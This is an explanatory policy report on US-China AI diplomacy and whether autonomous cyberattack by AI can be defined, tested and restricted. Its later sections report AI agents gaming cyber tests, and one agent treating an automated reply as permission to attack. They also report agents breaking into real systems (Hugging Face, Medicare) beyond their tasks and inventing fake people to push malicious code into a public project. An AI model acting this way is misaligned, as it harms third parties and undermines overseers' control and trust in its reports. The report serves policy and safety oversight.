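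Several middle powers publicly support controls while building their own offensive cyber units. Australia and Canada endorsed the September 2026 call to control frontier models. Australia announced in 2022 that it would spend A$9.9 billion over ten years on its signals intelligence agency and triple its offensive cyber capability. Canada's signals intelligence agency has been authorised since 2019 to carry out offensive cyber operations abroad.

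These countries also avoid choosing between the two largest AI powers. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes how Australia and Singapore signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November and then met Chinese leaders within days. Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, while Singapore emphasised cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. Such governments could carry messages between Washington and Beijing or help draft an agreement, but they cannot give up capabilities that other countries hold.

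### Why the most capable states resist binding limits

Intelligence services depend on secret access to foreign networks, and each way in eventually stops working because the owner patches a flaw or replaces a machine. Services therefore need a steady supply of new ways in, which a model good at finding zero-days can provide. Even a government that does not want to damage anything would lose a great deal by renouncing such a model, and its allies might lose too. According to Dutch press reports, the Netherlands' intelligence services broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and warned the Americans when the group attacked the State Department.

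Arms control usually begins with each side declaring its weapons, and the need for secrecy makes this very hard for cyber weapons. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia told each other how many strategic warheads they had deployed. Sharing these numbers weakened neither arsenal, because a missile works just as well after a rival has counted it. An exploit, however, stops working once the target learns what it is and repairs the flaw. Governments therefore cannot exchange inventories of their cyber weapons, and without a starting inventory nobody can show that a stockpile has shrunk.

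Each government also has reasons to doubt the other's word. American officials accused China in 2018 of breaking the 2015 pledge on commercial espionage, and Volt Typhoon's alleged intrusions went unnoticed for years. Complying alone becomes riskier as AI improves. A compliant government may tolerate the risk that a forbidden model gives a cheating government a slightly better supply of exploits, but if the model lets the cheating government run hundreds of operations at once, the compliant one could fall badly behind before it learned of the breach.

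The United States and China each expect to gain from leading in AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. An American official who believes this has little reason to accept equal limits, and a Chinese official who believes it would see a freeze as an agreement to stay behind. The two countries might agree more easily if they were level, but each would still have to give up hope of pulling ahead with its next model.

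The United States and China find it easier to agree on limits for nonstate actors than for themselves. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that after the Beijing summit in May, Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Such a promise would not require intelligence agencies to give up access to foreign networks or militaries to declare their weapons.

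### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official American and Chinese talks on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. Each side published its own account, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no substantive agreement in them. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute this partly to the makeup of the delegations. The White House sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, to discuss military uses of AI, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, who moved the conversation towards politics and trade.

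The United States and China agreed to a second round of intergovernmental dialogue in August 2024, when the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) translates the Chinese announcement. The second round did not take place under Biden. The only result from this period was the two governments' November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

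Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026 revived the subject. The company left Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. At their Beijing summit in mid-May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May, mentioning development and governance but not cyberattacks (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

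Officials made informal contact before the dialogue began. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where both countries signed the "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies", according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

Formal talks followed in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a trade meeting. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China mentioned AI only in the last sentence of its public account, saying that the teams had discussed it (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

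Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). It also said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's list of results kept the name "AI Dialogue" (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)) and said the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither list mentioned a limit on any AI system.

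According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that Washington expected both sides of the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also warn each other directly about serious incidents. Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same article. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, three days before the presidents met again.

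Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The most specific result on AI emerged a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. It is also unclear whether officials held the November round of the AI dialogue separately or counted the leaders' meeting as that round. The presidents were due to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

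By early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had published any agreement that limits what a cyber-capable AI model may do, who may build one or how an intelligence service may use it. The written results of the 2026 summits were a forum, an incident channel and promises to keep talking. EU law restricts what developers may release, but neither government has agreed to it.

### What the Shenzhen understanding would cover

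Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In cyber operations, the first wording would require human involvement in every decision AI makes during an operation, while the second would require it only at the launch of a major one.

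| Cyber operation | "Any military decision" | "Launch" of a "major military operation" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A civilian spy agency's agent chooses which foreign ministry to break into | Permitted | Permitted |
| An officer launches an agent, which then chooses which power stations to shut down | Forbidden | Permitted |
| An army's software disables a foreign server automatically after an intrusion | Forbidden | Permitted unless this counts as major |
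| A company publishes a model that can run a whole intrusion by itself | Permitted | Permitted |

Even the stricter wording would restrict only some of the activities described earlier in this report. It covers armed forces, so it would not have applied to most espionage, and it would not restrict building or selling AI systems. The looser wording would allow an officer to release a worm, since a person would have launched it. "Involved" is also weaker than "decides", because an officer who approves a model's list of targets has been involved.

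Xi's published remarks leave the question open, because he spoke of keeping AI in general under human control and did not mention launching operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, how anyone would monitor compliance, or which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, wartime pressure could lead commanders to rely on a machine's recommendations. He wants researchers to develop concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war, so that governments know which decisions to reserve for people.

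The understanding still has some value because both governments can now cite it in a crisis, and it gives their militaries a reason to discuss what "involved" means. It resembles the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, except that the nuclear statement was in writing.

### Whether the two governments have a bargain to make

Some analysts think that both Beijing and Washington could gain from limits on the most dangerous uses. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents multiplied. According to a text from the center, the major powers distrust each other so deeply that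 one could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate escalation. The center also worries that small groups or individuals could acquire biological capabilities that only state laboratories once had.

Paul Triolo, an American industry analyst, does not expect the dialogue to produce arms control, but thinks it could help the two governments manage crises by defining red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and use by third parties. Xiao and Triolo both argue from the risk of misunderstanding. That risk is a good reason to communicate but a weaker reason to give anything up, since the two governments can explain intrusions to each other and still carry them out.

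Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks Beijing mainly wants to close the gap with American AI, and he wants Washington to tighten export controls to keep the largest possible lead. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he wants the talks to aim for safety agreements that would hold back Chinese AI to some degree and American AI only a little. He also thinks tougher export controls would not rule out cooperation on safety.

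McGuire's approach might persuade Washington to sign, but it gives Beijing little reason to. China would have to limit its own development while the United States kept its lead and continued to restrict the supply of chips. The offer might interest Beijing if Chinese leaders feared an AI disaster more than falling behind, or if they expected to stay behind anyway. Their public remarks on human control lend some support to the first possibility, but China's effort to build its own chip industry suggests that they do not expect to stay behind.

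MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, think both Triolo and McGuire expect too much at this stage. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about three kinds of risk: offensive cyber capability, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare methods for testing models before release and containing them. Neither side would make promises in exchange for concessions, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" discussion and action. Red lines and limits on release might follow once the two sides had built some trust.

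They base this on the 2024 nuclear statement. In their reading, each leader agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons because he thought it sensible for his own country, not because the other agreed. The diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so.

The nuclear example also shows the limits of parallel action. It works where each government would restrain itself anyway, which may be true of self-spreading agents, since a worm can return to the country that released it. It is much less likely to work for hidden access to foreign power grids, which neither side will abandon on its own. Limiting that access would require an agreed exchange and a way for each side to check that the other had complied. Even sharing test methods carries a risk, because a good test of whether a model can break into a network also shows whoever has it how to make the model better at doing so.

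American and Chinese analysts disagree most clearly about what belongs on the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing model weights. They think China would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back its companies, and they note that Washington encourages open models. McGuire also wants to exclude export controls, but his aim is to protect them.

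Chinese commentators are less willing to separate the subjects. According to a Fudan University analysis of the Beijing summit, the trade negotiators now handled AI, and the talks would probably lean towards export controls and the governance of models. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times that the two governments had to manage their dispute over the November chip rule to keep relations from deteriorating, and that Washington should take the first steps. Wu Xinbo of Fudan was more optimistic. He said the American midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, and officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice.

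Others in China doubt American motives. Before the September summit, state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more controls, which they thought would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If that prediction is right, chip controls will lose value as a bargaining tool, and Washington would gain more by trading some of them away soon than by waiting. American officials have shown no interest in doing so.

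Even if the American and Chinese presidents both wanted an agreement on models, they would have trouble carrying it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution that can test models and also has authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic skill and access to the top leadership. In the United States in 2026, the Commerce Department controlled exports, the NSA decided which models were capable enough for early review, and the Treasury led the talks with China. An American negotiator could promise to share test results only if the agencies that held them agreed.

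Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum with regular meetings and a narrow scope, modelled partly on the talks that the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998 about encounters at sea. They want it in place before a crisis. The naval talks show that such a forum can last for decades but can close when relations are worst. Beijing cancelled them in August 2022, after U.S. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

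## Whether a line against autonomous attack can be written and tested

If American and Chinese experts begin to compare their tests of AI models, they will have to agree on what to test for. The best-known candidate is the cyberattack clause in the scientists' 2024 Beijing statement, which rules out any AI system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or "equivalent harm". Each part of that wording can be read in more than one way, so the clause could forbid only future systems or also models that companies already sell.

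### The Beijing clause word by word

The words "able to" make the clause a rule on capability, but a model may refuse to break into a bank when its developer's safeguards are on and agree when they are off. Good safeguards can make a dangerous model permissible under the rule if "system" means the whole product, but not if it means the underlying model, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

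Measured ability also depends on computing power and chance. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that its measurements of capability change when it lets an agent use more computing power. A model that completes a simulated intrusion in one run out of five on average would still fail ten runs in a row about 11 percent of the time, and a tester who stopped there might certify it as safe. An attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 89 percent of the time, if the failures did not alert the victim. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on a computing budget, a number of runs and a success rate at which a model counts as "able".

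"Autonomously" is the easiest word to evade. A government could argue that its system falls outside the clause because it needs an officer's approval at some point. The Future Society reports that experts discussing weapons at the Athens Roundtable thought it would always be difficult to verify whether a person was merely "rubber-stamping" a step that the machine had directed. A stricter test would ignore approvals and depend on what the person contributed. Under this test, a model would be autonomous if it needed only one sentence stating the goal to do the rest.

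The word "execute" excludes tools that only help a human intruder, although the victim may suffer the same damage. Some summaries of the red lines drop this limit. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes a ban on developing systems that "enable" cyberattacks, which could cover almost any capable programming assistant. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the later Global Call as a proposal to ban certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks. A government could accept such a ban without giving up any system.

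The clause gives no figure for its harm threshold, and testers could not measure the harm anyway, because a simulated company has no customers to lose. Harm also depends on the victim, since the same intrusion might cost a bakery a day's takings and a bank a billion dollars. The clause also lacks a baseline. WannaCry caused serious losses without a person directing each attack, so even a weak AI agent that could release a copy of an old worm might count as "able". A workable clause would have to cover only harm that attackers could not already cause with ordinary software.

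### The thresholds developers use

Developers' own thresholds specify more exactly how well defended the target is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind published thresholds in 2024 and Meta in 2025.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Target |
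| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing clause | Carry out an attack that causes serious loss, autonomously | Any |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks | Organisations with limited security |
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations |
| Meta, 2025 | Automate a break-in from start to finish | A company network that follows best practice |
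| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Hardened systems, and "many" of them for zero-days |

Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to the Beijing clause because a model reaches it by attacking easy targets. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed advanced cyber operations as a subject for investigation but set no formal threshold for them.

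OpenAI sets a far higher bar for harm than the Beijing scientists did. Its framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya attack, which caused more than $10 billion in damage, would fall short. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but it sets its thresholds with severe ones in mind. It also requires that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, but the Beijing clause has no such baseline.

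The item in OpenAI's framework that most resembles the Beijing clause is "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing them. OpenAI studies this as a research category, and a model that has the ability does not reach the High or Critical threshold for that reason alone.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the High cyber level also includes models that "meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions, whether or not they act autonomously. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk by how much a model lowers the barriers for malicious people or increases the damage they can do. OpenAI thus uses both autonomy and assistance as tests. A treaty would need one test, or an explicit statement that either is enough.

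In China, the consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a joint framework in 2025 that uses "red line" for an intolerable risk and "yellow line" for an early warning. Its ratings depend on what a model can do, where it is deployed and who might misuse it. A capable model could therefore be rated differently on a sealed research server than on a public download page, which a rule based only on capability would not allow. In July 2025 the laboratory reported that none of the models it had tested crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. That finding predates every model discussed below.

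### What a cyber range proves

AISI begins with 95 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent on average and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Short tasks do not show whether a model can carry out the steps of an attack in sequence, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are closed, simulated networks. On one range, models attempt a 32-step intrusion called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and GPT-5.5 later did so in two of ten attempts.

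AISI describes an earlier test network as small and weakly defended, and spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose security design had gone through review and in which the builders had planted no route for an attacker. The builders expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

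GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had switched off the public versions' cyber safeguards. It regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' ability, because a model may do better with other tools or a larger budget.

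Such a success is strong evidence that the model can find weaknesses, combine them and reach its goal without human help. It is much weaker evidence that the model could do this against a target with people defending it, because security staff might notice the intruder, disconnect the machine it had taken and change the passwords it had stolen. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

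Haigh also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A range without defenders is quite similar to a small water company's network that nobody watches at night. The Beijing clause does not require a hardened target, so success against a weak one may be enough to cross it. Adding human defenders would make the range more realistic but harder to use for a treaty, because a model's score would depend on who was on shift.

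Testers also have to check how a model reached its score. All five models AISI examined for cheating tried to get around the rules of its cyber tests, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A shortcut can make a model look better at the intended task than it is, but it can also reveal a skill the test's designers did not think to measure.

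### How OpenAI rated Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive OpenAI's Critical rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had reached the model in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and took full control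 of a hardened operating system.

The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and it is debatable whether these results amount to "many". Despite the doubt, OpenAI treated the threshold as met and accepted a delay to its own product. A government with the same doubt about a secret military model would have good reason to decide that the threshold had not been met.

OpenAI released Astra despite the rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and called Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI had judged its own safeguards sufficient and limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In practice, the strictest cyber threshold that any model is publicly known to have crossed set conditions on release.

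### What a model does without being asked

A rule on behaviour would forbid an agent, however skilled, to attack a target that no person chose. To test it, evaluators give a model an ordinary task and an opportunity to break the rules.

OpenAI based such a test on the July incident at Hugging Face. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, some of them perhaps impossible, and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

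AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real computer was at risk. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to listed, local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

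Both results may be right, because the two tests gave the models different opportunities for misconduct, and a model can learn to avoid one kind without avoiding the rest. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so it reflects skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model. AISI warns that a model may act differently if it detects signs of a simulation. A government could accurately report that its model had passed one behaviour test, and the same model could still fail a test run by someone else.

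Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that requires authorisation would have to specify that the authorisation come from a person who knows what the agent is about to do.

### Four incidents in 2026

Agents reached real systems in several tests during 2026, and these cases show how the Beijing clause would work in practice.

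During a July evaluation that OpenAI had ordered, its agents broke into Hugging Face's production database, though nobody had told them to. The known harm is the breach itself and the cost of dealing with it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the incident as one of two developments that had made better containment more urgent.

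This case probably falls short if the clause requires an actual serious loss. If the clause covers the ability to cause one, the agents came close to demonstrating it, since a system that can break into a technology company unaided could presumably break into a business where the damage would cost far more.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The testers had ordered attacks only on simulated targets, and Claude's instructions had said that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later counted four incidents, and a further search of its records found no other cases as severe.

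The known harm is again unauthorised entry, which would not ordinarily count as serious financial loss. A behaviour rule based on what the agent believed might excuse Claude, since it had reason to think the targets were not real, but a rule based on the owners' consent would not.

AISI's own tests also caused an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with the developers' filters off and internet access deliberately on. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code.

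AISI had not ordered any of this and found that it caused no real-world harm. It had not told the agents to avoid outside targets, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The attack failed, so it neither caused a serious loss nor showed that the model could cause one. But AISI says that several cases came close to succeeding, and that stopping them depended on alert people.

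In September the prime minister of Australia, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists the case among incidents that happened during testing, and nothing suggests that anyone ordered the intrusion. Exposing government files can be serious without costing anyone money, so negotiators would have to decide whether it counts as "equivalent harm", which the Beijing text does not settle.

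How the clause applies to each of these four cases is arguable. All four would clearly violate a rule that agents must stay out of systems whose owners have not consented. The Global Call's example, a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents, would have covered none of them, because the agents were running in tests, not in products on sale.

The incidents also show a conflict between writing a capability line and enforcing it. To learn what a model can do, a tester has to switch off its safeguards, set it a hard task and make the conditions realistic. AISI and Anthropic both did so, and their agents then attacked third parties. A treaty that required every government to run such tests would make accidents more likely unless it also set containment rules.

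### Which wording could still work

A line that bans models able to attack weakly defended networks on their own would come too late. Several models have already completed The Last Ones, a test of this ability, and two have completed the much harder Zero Energy. Governments that adopted the line would have to ask companies to withdraw products already in use, including those that defenders rely on to repair software.

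A treaty could draw the line higher, at models that can defeat an active security team. There is no public evidence that any model has reliably done so. However, AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved through 2026, but two models solved it by 1 December. A treaty that took three years to negotiate would need a threshold well above anything that today's tests can measure.

An agreement could still restrict the release of models, because the ones that solved Zero Energy are closed and their developers can control who uses the cyber functions and on what terms. The rule could forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model above a stated threshold, or to sell access to it without safeguards that an independent tester has approved. Inspectors can test a product more easily than a hidden laboratory model, though the result will not be perfect. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's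 tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, and OpenAI relies on filters and account checks to catch the rest.

Governments have little time to adopt a release line. In a 2026 comparison, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model that performs about as well on cyber tasks as GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

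A line on authorisation does not depend on any capability threshold, so better models would not make it obsolete. It might read:

> No state or developer shall run an AI agent that can enter other people's computers unless it confines the agent to systems whose owners have consented or that a named person has approved as targets under the law of the state concerned.

The duty falls on whoever runs the agent, so operators could not excuse an attack by saying that nobody intended it. The victim can supply much of the evidence, since the owner of a computer knows whether it gave consent. The drafters would have to decide whether every stray agent is a breach or whether operators are at fault only if they were careless. AISI's own remedies suggest that reasonable care would include allowing internet access only where the tester can justify it and using monitoring that can block an agent while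 it runs.

An intelligence service could attack any target it chose if a named person approved, so a line against autonomous attack would restrain spies and militaries very little. No major power would sign without that exception. The line would still require signatories to keep their AI agents under control, stop any that stray and tell the government of the country those agents entered. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and they could add this duty to it without first agreeing on how capable a model may be.

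## Whether cyber skill can be limited apart from coding skill

A duty to keep AI agents under control does not reduce their hacking skill. Governments could more easily accept a limit on that skill if developers could remove it from a model without losing the programming ability that customers pay for. Developers and academic researchers have tried to do this at every stage of building a model, with partial success.

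### Why the two skills grow together

Finding a flaw in a program means reading its code, working out how it would handle input its author did not expect, and running it to check. Programmers do the same when they debug their own work.

A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, shows how little finding flaws depends on knowing about attacks. The library keeps a table of which section of a picture each block of pixels belongs to. The highest number an entry can hold is 65,535, which the program also uses to mean that a block belongs to no section yet. If someone builds a picture with 65,536 sections, the last section's number matches that marker, and the program writes data outside the memory reserved for it. Human reviewers and automatic testing tools had missed this for 16 years. A programmer who notices the flaw can fix it by adding a check, and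 an attacker can use the same knowledge to build such a picture.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at patching. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

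Outsiders cannot check this account, because Anthropic does not publish its training data, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out security problems among ordinary programming exercises. But the pattern has recurred in models that Anthropic says it did not train for cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with the stronger Mythos 5. The coding scores in the last column are for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, whose filters send some requests to Opus 4.8.

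| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 or Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming tasks solved (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% |
| Score for code that meets a project's standards (FrontierCode) | 46.5% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Software targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack exercises completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

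Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of programming tasks solved rose by ten percentage points, while the number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold. Part of the increase in exploits comes from counting only finished ones. Opus 4.8 had already made at least partial progress in 69 percent of its attempts, and Opus 5 did so in 87 percent.

An exploit usually consists of several steps that all have to work, so a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a large gain at the end. If there are eight steps, a model that gets each one right 75 percent of the time will finish about 10 percent of its exploits, and one that does so 92 percent of the time will finish about half. Programmers want the same reliability for their own long tasks, so a developer who improves it for them also improves it for attackers.

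### Anthropic's attempts to hold cyber skill back

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to separate the two skills during training. It said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" in Opus 4.7, ITPro reports. According to The Decoder, the model still improved a lot at coding. It was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison does not show how much the experiment achieved.

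Anthropic withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but Opus 5's cyber scores rose anyway, which Quartz (2026) calls a byproduct of broader improvements. Opus 5's results still show some separation between cyber and coding skill. It matched Fable 5 on the two coding tests and Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it was much worse at turning flaws into exploits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. But the lack of cyber training cannot be the whole explanation, since Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview on such tasks either.

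Sonnet 5 is another case where coding skill and cyber skill diverged. It scored 17 percent on FrontierBench, a set of hard engineering and science tasks, close to Opus 4.8's 18.7 percent. But it completed only 3.3 percent of the multi-stage attack exercises, compared with 24.4 percent for Opus 4.8. Two models that are similarly useful to an engineer can therefore differ a good deal in how useful they are to an intruder.

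A treaty could build on this by asking developers not to train general-purpose models to write exploits. Judging by Opus 5's coding scores, programmers would lose little. The gain in security would also be modest, because AISI judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small company networks with weak security. An intruder who can use a stolen password or a published exploit does not need a model that writes new exploits.

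### Leaving attack material out of the training data

There is better evidence from biology that developers can keep a model ignorant of something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of several small models. The filtered models did poorly on questions about such threats but about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, even with some 300 million words and word fragments of the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question.

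In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. In a model with a billion weights, restoring the missing knowledge took more than twenty times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. They used medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects, and their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model.

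Cyber material is harder than pathogen material to filter out of training data without harming a model's other skills. Few customers need text about making a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers learn from descriptions of flaws in code. A security advisory explains what went wrong and how to repair it, and a course on writing safe code has to describe the attacks that unsafe code allows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours filtering much smaller pieces of text than whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents and removing those documents also removes good material. It also cites findings that a model trained on less of the unwanted material can be harder to teach when to refuse requests on that subject.

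Even strict filtering of training data would probably leave much of a model's cyber skill in place. Nobody had described Mythos Preview's zero-days before it found them, so it cannot have learned them from its training data. An agent with internet access can also look up what its developer left out, as the Toronto worm did when it read public advisories on flaws newer than its model. Filtering would harm coding performance mainly by making code less secure, because a programming assistant that had never seen a description of a common flaw would be more likely to write that flaw into its users' software.

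### Removing knowledge afterwards

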